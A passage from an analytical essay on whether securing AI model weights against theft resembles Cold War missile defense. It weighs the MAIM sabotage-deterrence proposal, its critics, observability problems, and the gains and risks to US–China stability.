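RAND's 2024 assessment of level 5 supports the first of these claims, but that support will weaken if current work on level 5 succeeds. Whether strict security is self-destructive depends on what it covers, because protecting weights hampers research much less than protecting algorithmic insights does.

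Even ineffective security could cause escalation, because rivals respond to what a defense might become, as Lamb and Grego argue about the Golden Dome. The rival would have to notice the effort and take it seriously, and so far there is no public sign that China has.

This split closely resembles a thin missile defense against North Korea, which Russia can tolerate because its own missiles would still get through. But thin defenses have tended to grow, and security for weights may too. If AI makes terrorists better hackers, keeping them out could require level 4, which would also stop most ordinary Chinese operations. An American company could not then follow both the paper's advice to keep terrorists out and its advice to stay vulnerable to rival superpowers.

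The split position also assumes that a superpower would guard any model weights it stole, since terrorists could otherwise steal them from it. Thin missile defense does not have this problem, because a Russian missile that gets past it does not become available to North Korea.

### Objections and replies

A country can disable a threatening project in time only if it knows how far along the project is. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that it would know. Spies can count chips and data centers, but a better algorithm is much harder to see. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, although the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years. Progress might also come too quickly to follow, or in any of a dozen companies. Arnold warns that the United States might see China collecting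 chips for an ordinary national cloud service, mistake this for a threatening project, and sabotage it, or that it might miss a new method and do nothing.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to notice it, and they want inspections and other forms of transparency to supplement spying. This answers only part of the objection, because a government that has threatened sabotage is under more pressure to act on bad intelligence. The inspections are still mostly proposals.

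In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that nobody would know what triggers an attack. Unlike a nuclear strike, AI progress comes in many small steps, none of which may seem worth a war. Sabotage might also fail, or the company might rebuild elsewhere. And China might not dare to attempt it, because the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If the Americans think China is bluffing, the threat won't deter them.

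Hendrycks and Khoja answer the first point by saying that full automation of AI research is a usable red line. They add that vague threats can work too. The United States has never specified how severe an attack on its power grid would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threshold. They answer the second point by saying that sabotage need not end a project. Delays, and the effort of guarding against more of them, would slow it down, and each act of sabotage would show how seriously the other side took the matter.

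The second answer is better than the first. A delay of some months may be enough to keep one country from getting far ahead. But a company could hand its research over to AI gradually, so officials could argue for a long time about whether it had crossed the line, whereas everyone would recognize a national blackout. The threat also works only if both governments already believe that superintelligence could be decisive, and Delaney notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's methods will lead to it.

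The third objection is political. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all of RAND, called threats to sabotage another country's AI "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defense for aggression, because the coercion comes from the country seeking total dominance.

That is a fair reply if the project is a bid for dominance. But a company training its next commercial model may look much the same from outside. A greedy state, in Glaser's sense, that only wanted to hold back a competitor would offer the same justification. Whether a threat counts as self-defense therefore depends on how well the threatening state can see what its rival is doing, which is the problem Arnold raised.

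### Whether a data center is more like a city or a silo

Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, argues in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that the proposal gets the Cold War backward. In Mazarr's view, the nuclear peace held because both sides had protected their retaliatory forces, so neither could carry out a successful first strike. MAIM would instead make striking first a permanent policy. Mazarr also doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

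Mazarr recommends nearly the opposite of MAIM. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would harden its own projects, spread them out and build spare capacity so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also draw lessons from the Cold War and want a more resilient AI industry.

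Both camps can appeal to the thinking behind the treaty because it treated cities and missile silos differently. Leaving cities exposed kept their own governments cautious, but leaving silos exposed tempted the other side to shoot first. Hendrycks and colleagues treat data centers like cities and argue that their vulnerability keeps the peace, while Mazarr treats them like silos that invite attack if left vulnerable.

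Which comparison fits better depends on how suddenly AI could make one country dominant. If a recursion, in which AI does AI research by itself, could do it within months, a rival's ability to stop the project might be the only check on it. If the advantage builds up slowly and unevenly, as Mazarr expects, no single project is worth a war, and leaving one exposed only tempts rivals to attack it. Mazarr reports that most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition with no decisive moment in sight. The American lead has stayed at some months, which fits that view so far, but it is little evidence of what would happen in a recursion, which the case for MAIM depends on.

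### Locks against copying and walls against sabotage

Fortifying a data center means making it hard to damage, while securing weights means making them hard to copy. A company could in principle do either without the other. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller notes that "harder" means something different for a building, a piece of software and an employee whom a rival might corrupt. In practice many of the same precautions serve both purposes, and one works against the other:

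| Measure | Effect on copying the weights | Effect on sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware limits on how fast data can leave | Much harder | Little |
| Encryption while chips are using the weights | Harder | Little |
| A network with no outside connection | Much harder | Harder |
| Screening staff and restricting their access | Harder | Harder |
| Guards and physical barriers | Harder | Harder |
| Spare copies at several sites | Easier, since there is more to steal | Harder, since the company can recover |
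| Reinforced or underground buildings | Little | Harder |

A company that wanted to protect its weights without alarming a rival could concentrate on the first two measures and avoid the last two. But it could not reach level 5 this way, because that level also requires an isolated network and far stricter control of people and buildings. A foreign government that learned of those measures could not easily tell whether they were meant to stop thieves or saboteurs, because they would stop both.

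Theft and sabotage are also connected for a rival, since both are ways to counter a threatening project. Hendrycks and colleagues list stealing weights among the actions a state might take against such a project. A reader defending the paper, in a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, explains that theft reduces the gap in capabilities between the two states. If so, security that prevented only copying would still remove one of a rival's milder options.

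Delaney concludes that anyone who favors MAIM should oppose level 5. Weaker security lets rivals see more and keeps cyberattacks effective, so they have less reason to use force. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) similarly argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes, which they call a "dangerously unstable situation". Delaney adds that China does not seem to have a long-range missile that the Americans could recognize in flight as non-nuclear. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

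This is the best argument that securing weights could be dangerous, and it differs from the fear of a missile shield. A shield takes away the rival's last resort, retaliation, while weight security takes away some of its earlier, less violent options and leaves the violent ones, since even a perfectly secured data center can be found by satellite and attacked. How much this matters depends on whether the rival would ever use violence. Mueller suggests that China may be content to let the Americans reach advanced AI first and then make better use of it themselves. In that case, China would want to spy, and an attack would get in its way. If the weights were out of reach, China could still follow through distillation and its own research, though more slowly.

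Theft is also a strange kind of sabotage, because it gives a second country a copy of the most advanced model instead of slowing the project that built it. In the earlier example, a rival nine months behind steals a model and is then only two months behind. Halting the leader's work for seven months while the rival's continues would produce the same gap. A government that feared American dominance might be satisfied with either, but one that feared the Americans losing control of their AI would gain nothing from the theft and would have a second project to worry about.

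For both reasons, the paper's case for leaving weights open to a superpower is weaker than its case against fortifying data centers. It has more force as an argument for letting rivals see what is going on. Arnold warns in AI Frontiers that there is a fine line between spying to monitor a rival's progress and stealing secrets to get ahead of it. Limits on how fast data can leave would draw that line more clearly. At 100 kilobytes per second, the two-terabyte file of weights in the earlier example takes 231 days to copy. A thousand pages of text, about two megabytes, takes 20 seconds:

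2,000,000 bytes ÷ 100,000 bytes per second = 20 seconds

A spy inside such a company could report that a recursion had begun without being able to steal the model. The same 20 seconds would be enough to steal many algorithmic insights, but those are hard to protect anyway.

American security specialists tend to group the threats together instead. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, calls for a national strategy to deter theft, sabotage and coercion, and for deciding on responses, such as sanctions, in advance. Any American government would find it hard to announce that it would tolerate the theft of its companies' best models for the sake of stability. In the 1972 treaty that Hendrycks and colleagues took as their model, each side promised not to interfere with the satellites that watched its missile sites, which is a precedent for tolerating observation but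 not theft.

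## Where the missile defense comparison fails

In some ways, protecting model weights looks much less threatening than missile defense, and one of these differences gives a rival a reason to welcome it. Other differences are reassuring only if an AI lead stays too small to become a decisive military advantage.

### What a rival keeps

A missile shield threatens a rival's last resort because, if it works, the rival can no longer retaliate. If American companies made their weights impossible to steal, China would lose only the chance to copy them. It would keep its missiles, chips and engineers, so it could still destroy American cities and train its own models.

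The best reply is that a large enough AI lead might later threaten China's missiles too. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that very advanced AI could find the submarines and mobile launchers that a retaliatory force relies on, or design a missile shield that works.

James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts this. He argues that an attacker would have to destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden store of warheads at about the same time, using thousands of pieces of equipment that nobody could test together beforehand. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and choose its moves by tossing coins, which no AI could predict without information it would not have. If AI made submarines visible in the open ocean, the United States, Russia and China could move theirs to large lakes. A country facing a perfect shield could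 smuggle bombs in ahead of time, much as criminals smuggle drugs.

This is a strong argument against a perfect first strike, but an imperfect one could still frighten a rival. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 100 hidden launchers and that AI raises an attacker's chance of destroying each of them from 90 percent to 99. The chance of destroying them all is still poor:

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

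The average number of launchers that survive falls from ten to one, and even a thin shield might stop the missile from one launcher. Fearon accepts that AI could weaken existing retaliatory forces, but he expects the threatened country to restore them with new weapons and better hiding places. That would be slow, expensive and perhaps dangerous.

Fearon also doubts that an AI lead would let a country coerce a nuclear power. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet the United States has not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right, securing American model weights would reduce China's influence and wealth somewhat but would not endanger its survival.

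### Whether a lock is like a hardened silo

Cold War strategists disagreed about many kinds of defense, but most approved of protecting a retaliatory force. Schelling thought enemies could even cooperate on this. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, which opposed the 1972 treaty, says nobody can argue that defending missile silos is destabilizing.

A company that secures its weights is also protecting the asset itself. If the weights are like a missile in a silo, the history of area defense is the wrong comparison, and better security should reassure a rival.

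A hardened silo protects a missile from destruction but does not stop another country from having equally good missiles. Weight security protects only the owner's exclusive possession of a model, since the owner would still have the model after a theft. The silo is a better comparison for Mazarr's proposal to harden AI projects against attack.

Strategists also approved of hardened silos because they are less useful to a country that plans to fire first, since its silos will be empty when the reply arrives. But secure weights are as useful to a country that plans to attack as to one that plans to wait. If a model is mainly a means of dominance, protecting it prolongs the owner's advantage. The security is then more like the German fortifications of 1936, which freed Germany to act elsewhere, than like hardened silos.

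Some models would be like missiles in silos. Suppose an AI model guards a military network against hackers. A rival that steals the weights can practice on its own copy until it finds an attack the model misses, without the owner seeing any of the attempts. Securing the weights makes the network more likely to survive a surprise attack.

*AI Security Priorities* suggests that special hardware for holding weights could make AI usable in highly sensitive national security settings, where existing protection is inadequate. The hardware could hold models that defend networks or models that plan attacks, and a foreign government could not tell which from the hardware alone.

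### Security that outsiders cannot see

A satellite can count interceptors and radars, but it cannot show whether a data center employee is able to copy the weights. This may help explain why weight security has caused no known protest, since governments have had nothing as visible to condemn as the launchers in Seongju. A rival can also test digital security in a way that it could never test a missile shield, because its spy agency can try to break into a company's network every week. If the agency succeeds, it learns something about the company's security that the company doesn't know. It learns less from a failure, because the attempt may have been poor.

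Secrecy is more worrying when it hides the model as well as the security around it. In AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold expects rivals that believe an AI lead would be decisive to adopt the extreme secrecy of the Cold War, and perhaps to pretend to be further behind than they are. A Chinese planner who could not see what an American company was developing might prepare for the worst, as McNamara did in 1966.

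Inspections would be difficult. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses are so alike and so closely mixed that inspectors would have to see commercial and military secrets to check whether a country was obeying a limit. An inspector who examined how a company guarded its weights would also learn a good deal about how to steal them.

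Vaynman and Volpe expect breakthroughs to remain fairly public because private companies have strong economic reasons to publicize them. Outsiders can study Chinese open-weight models in detail and buy access to most leading American ones. But a company can announce a powerful model without giving a rival any way to measure it, as Anthropic tried to do with Mythos Preview.

Better security might eventually make inspections easier. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that if special hardware controlled the weights, countries could make verifiable commitments about where a model runs and who may use it. Missile interceptors never offered a comparable way to verify commitments. The idea is still only a suggestion, and a rival would have to trust the hardware.

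The present calm may not last if either government comes to believe that a hidden model could decide the contest.

### Keeping models away from criminals and terrorists

American interceptors in Alaska do not protect people in Beijing, but securing the weights of American AI models might, because a terrorist could use a stolen model to make a biological weapon and release it in China.

Fearon considers this kind of danger more serious than a disarming first strike. If AI let anyone design and build a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, he writes, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. He thinks the United States and China might cooperate to prevent this, as the Americans and Soviets came to do against the spread of nuclear weapons. But he warns that cooperation would be harder with AI, because wide access to the technology has such large benefits.

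Nuclear powers have done more than tolerate each other's security measures. Brundage notes that countries with better controls on their nuclear weapons help others secure theirs, because almost nobody gains from a stolen bomb. For example, the United States and Russia worked closely to secure nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union collapsed.

Missile defense produced nothing comparable. Reagan offered at Reykjavik to share SDI, but Gorbachev did not take the offer seriously, pointing out that the Americans would not even share dairy equipment.

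A rival may still suspect that terrorists are an excuse, as China suspected that North Korea was an excuse for deploying THAAD. China's policy also limits how much it gains from the protection of American weights. Chinese companies publish the weights of models that are only months behind the best ones on sale, so a criminal who cannot steal an American model can wait for a similar Chinese one. Protecting American weights delays the criminal by a few months at most, unless Chinese developers also keep their most dangerous models private.

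Even so, protection against criminals, which China has reason to welcome, is more likely to work than protection against China. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on whether to merge the leading AI projects, points out that China is among the most capable thieves and has the strongest motive.

### When both countries lock their weights

Two equal missile shields can be more dangerous than none, as Kent's example showed, because they may tempt one side to strike first. Securing weights on both sides creates no such temptation, because each country keeps its own models and attacking first would not make the other's weights easier to steal.

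Protecting model weights would not require a treaty. The 1972 limits on missile defense held only while both superpowers accepted them, but a company can stop theft whether or not the thief has promised not to steal. Jervis argues that states cooperate more easily when each would lose little if the other cheated and gain little by cheating itself. If both sides had strong security, breaking a promise not to steal weights would do less harm and bring less gain.

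But equal security would benefit the two countries unequally. In the earlier example, better American security preserved an average of 4.9 months of a nine-month lead. Equally good Chinese security would gain China almost nothing, because the Americans have little reason to steal a model nine months behind their own, and they can download many Chinese models anyway. Security would help China in any field where it was ahead and would protect its military models, but for now the arrangement favors the leader. Kosygin had a similar reason in 1967 to resist a ban on missile defenses alone.

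Forethought thinks that making theft harder for China would probably reduce racing, because the United States could safely go more slowly. That is plausible for the United States, but China would have more reason to speed up.

### Months compared with decades

The United States took thirteen years to increase its interceptors from 8 to 44. By comparison, a nine-month AI lead may seem too short to frighten anyone.

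Suppose that an American model designs a new system for tracking submarines, and that the system takes five years to build. A rival nine months behind will have an equally good model long before the system works. If it uses that model to design a countermeasure, it still has more than four years to deploy it:

60 months − 9 months = 51 months

Mazarr makes a similar point about civilian technology, where people must still test discoveries and manufacture products. Vaynman and Volpe add that a country with a temporary lead would not know how large the lead was or how long it would last, which should discourage the country from drastic action.

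Hacking is an exception, because a model that can break into military networks doesn't need a factory. Fearon thinks a cyberattack on a nuclear command system would probably disable it only temporarily, so the attacker would have to follow it with a physical attack or overthrow the government. That makes hacking less useful for a disarming strike, but it could still do great damage during a short lead.

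The length of the lead in months would also mean something different if AI did research by itself. If it worked ten times as fast as people do now, a nine-month lead would contain as much progress as seven and a half years of research at the present speed:

9 months × 10 = 90 months

This acceleration worries Hendrycks and Khoja. Factories and weapons tests would not also speed up tenfold, so the military gap would grow more slowly than the research gap. But the rival would have less time to decide what to do. Soviet leaders had years to study SDI and learn that they could defeat it cheaply.

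### Security that companies would want anyway

An AI company would have reason to guard its weights even if China had no AI industry. Its closest competitors are often American, and Brundage wrote in early 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of the next. Interceptors against intercontinental missiles, by contrast, have never had a commercial use. A Chinese official can therefore attribute American companies' protection of their models to commercial competition rather than to rivalry with China.

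This explanation accounts for only some of the security, however. Brundage points out that a company may not suffer from a theft that the public never hears about, even if customers and national security do. A company that is the only one to adopt strict security may also fall behind its competitors. Companies that care only about profit will therefore probably do too little to stop the best state hackers. Reaching security level 5 may take government money or a legal requirement, and a rival state could reasonably treat either as a sign that the purpose was no longer just commercial.

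A single national AI project would be a much clearer sign of a bid for dominance. Forethought expects that such a project might provoke earlier and more serious attempts at theft. It might also lead China to slow American AI in other ways, such as by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

Private ownership can also make an AI lead sound more threatening than it is. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, advises the leading country not to oversell the military power of advanced AI. But Mueller admits that the US government has little influence over such claims, because companies and individuals have strong reasons to exaggerate to attract investment. Mueller also suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could control AI built by a private company, though the June 2026 order to Anthropic gave them less reason to doubt it.

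### Which differences matter most

The seven differences affect the comparison in different ways:

| Difference | Effect on the comparison | What could change this |
|---|---|---|
| Companies have commercial reasons to guard weights | Weakens it | The government pays for the security or takes over the projects |
| Both countries can secure their weights | Weakens it, though the leader gains more | The lead becomes large enough to threaten the other country |
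| Security also keeps out criminals and terrorists | Reverses it, since the rival benefits too | Criminals can get equally good models elsewhere |
| The rival keeps its nuclear forces and AI program | Depends on how decisive a lead would be | AI makes it much easier to find and destroy hidden launchers |
| Security protects the asset itself, like a silo | Reverses it for a model that defends, but not for a means of dominance | The owner puts the model to a different use |
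| Outsiders cannot see the security | Depends on how decisive a lead would be | Both countries accept a trustworthy way to check |
| Leads last months | Depends on how decisive a lead would be | AI greatly speeds up research |

The last four rows all assume that an AI lead brings only ordinary advantages, so they should not count as four separate reasons to reject the comparison. Under that assumption, China's missiles are safe, the protected models are not a means of dominance, secrecy hides little of importance, and a few months do not matter much. All four points become less reassuring if a lead could be decisive.

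Chinese leaders would act on their own estimate of how decisive a lead in AI would be, and that estimate might be wrong. Securing the weights would not by itself convince them that the lead was decisive, but it would make it harder for China to catch up by stealing a model.
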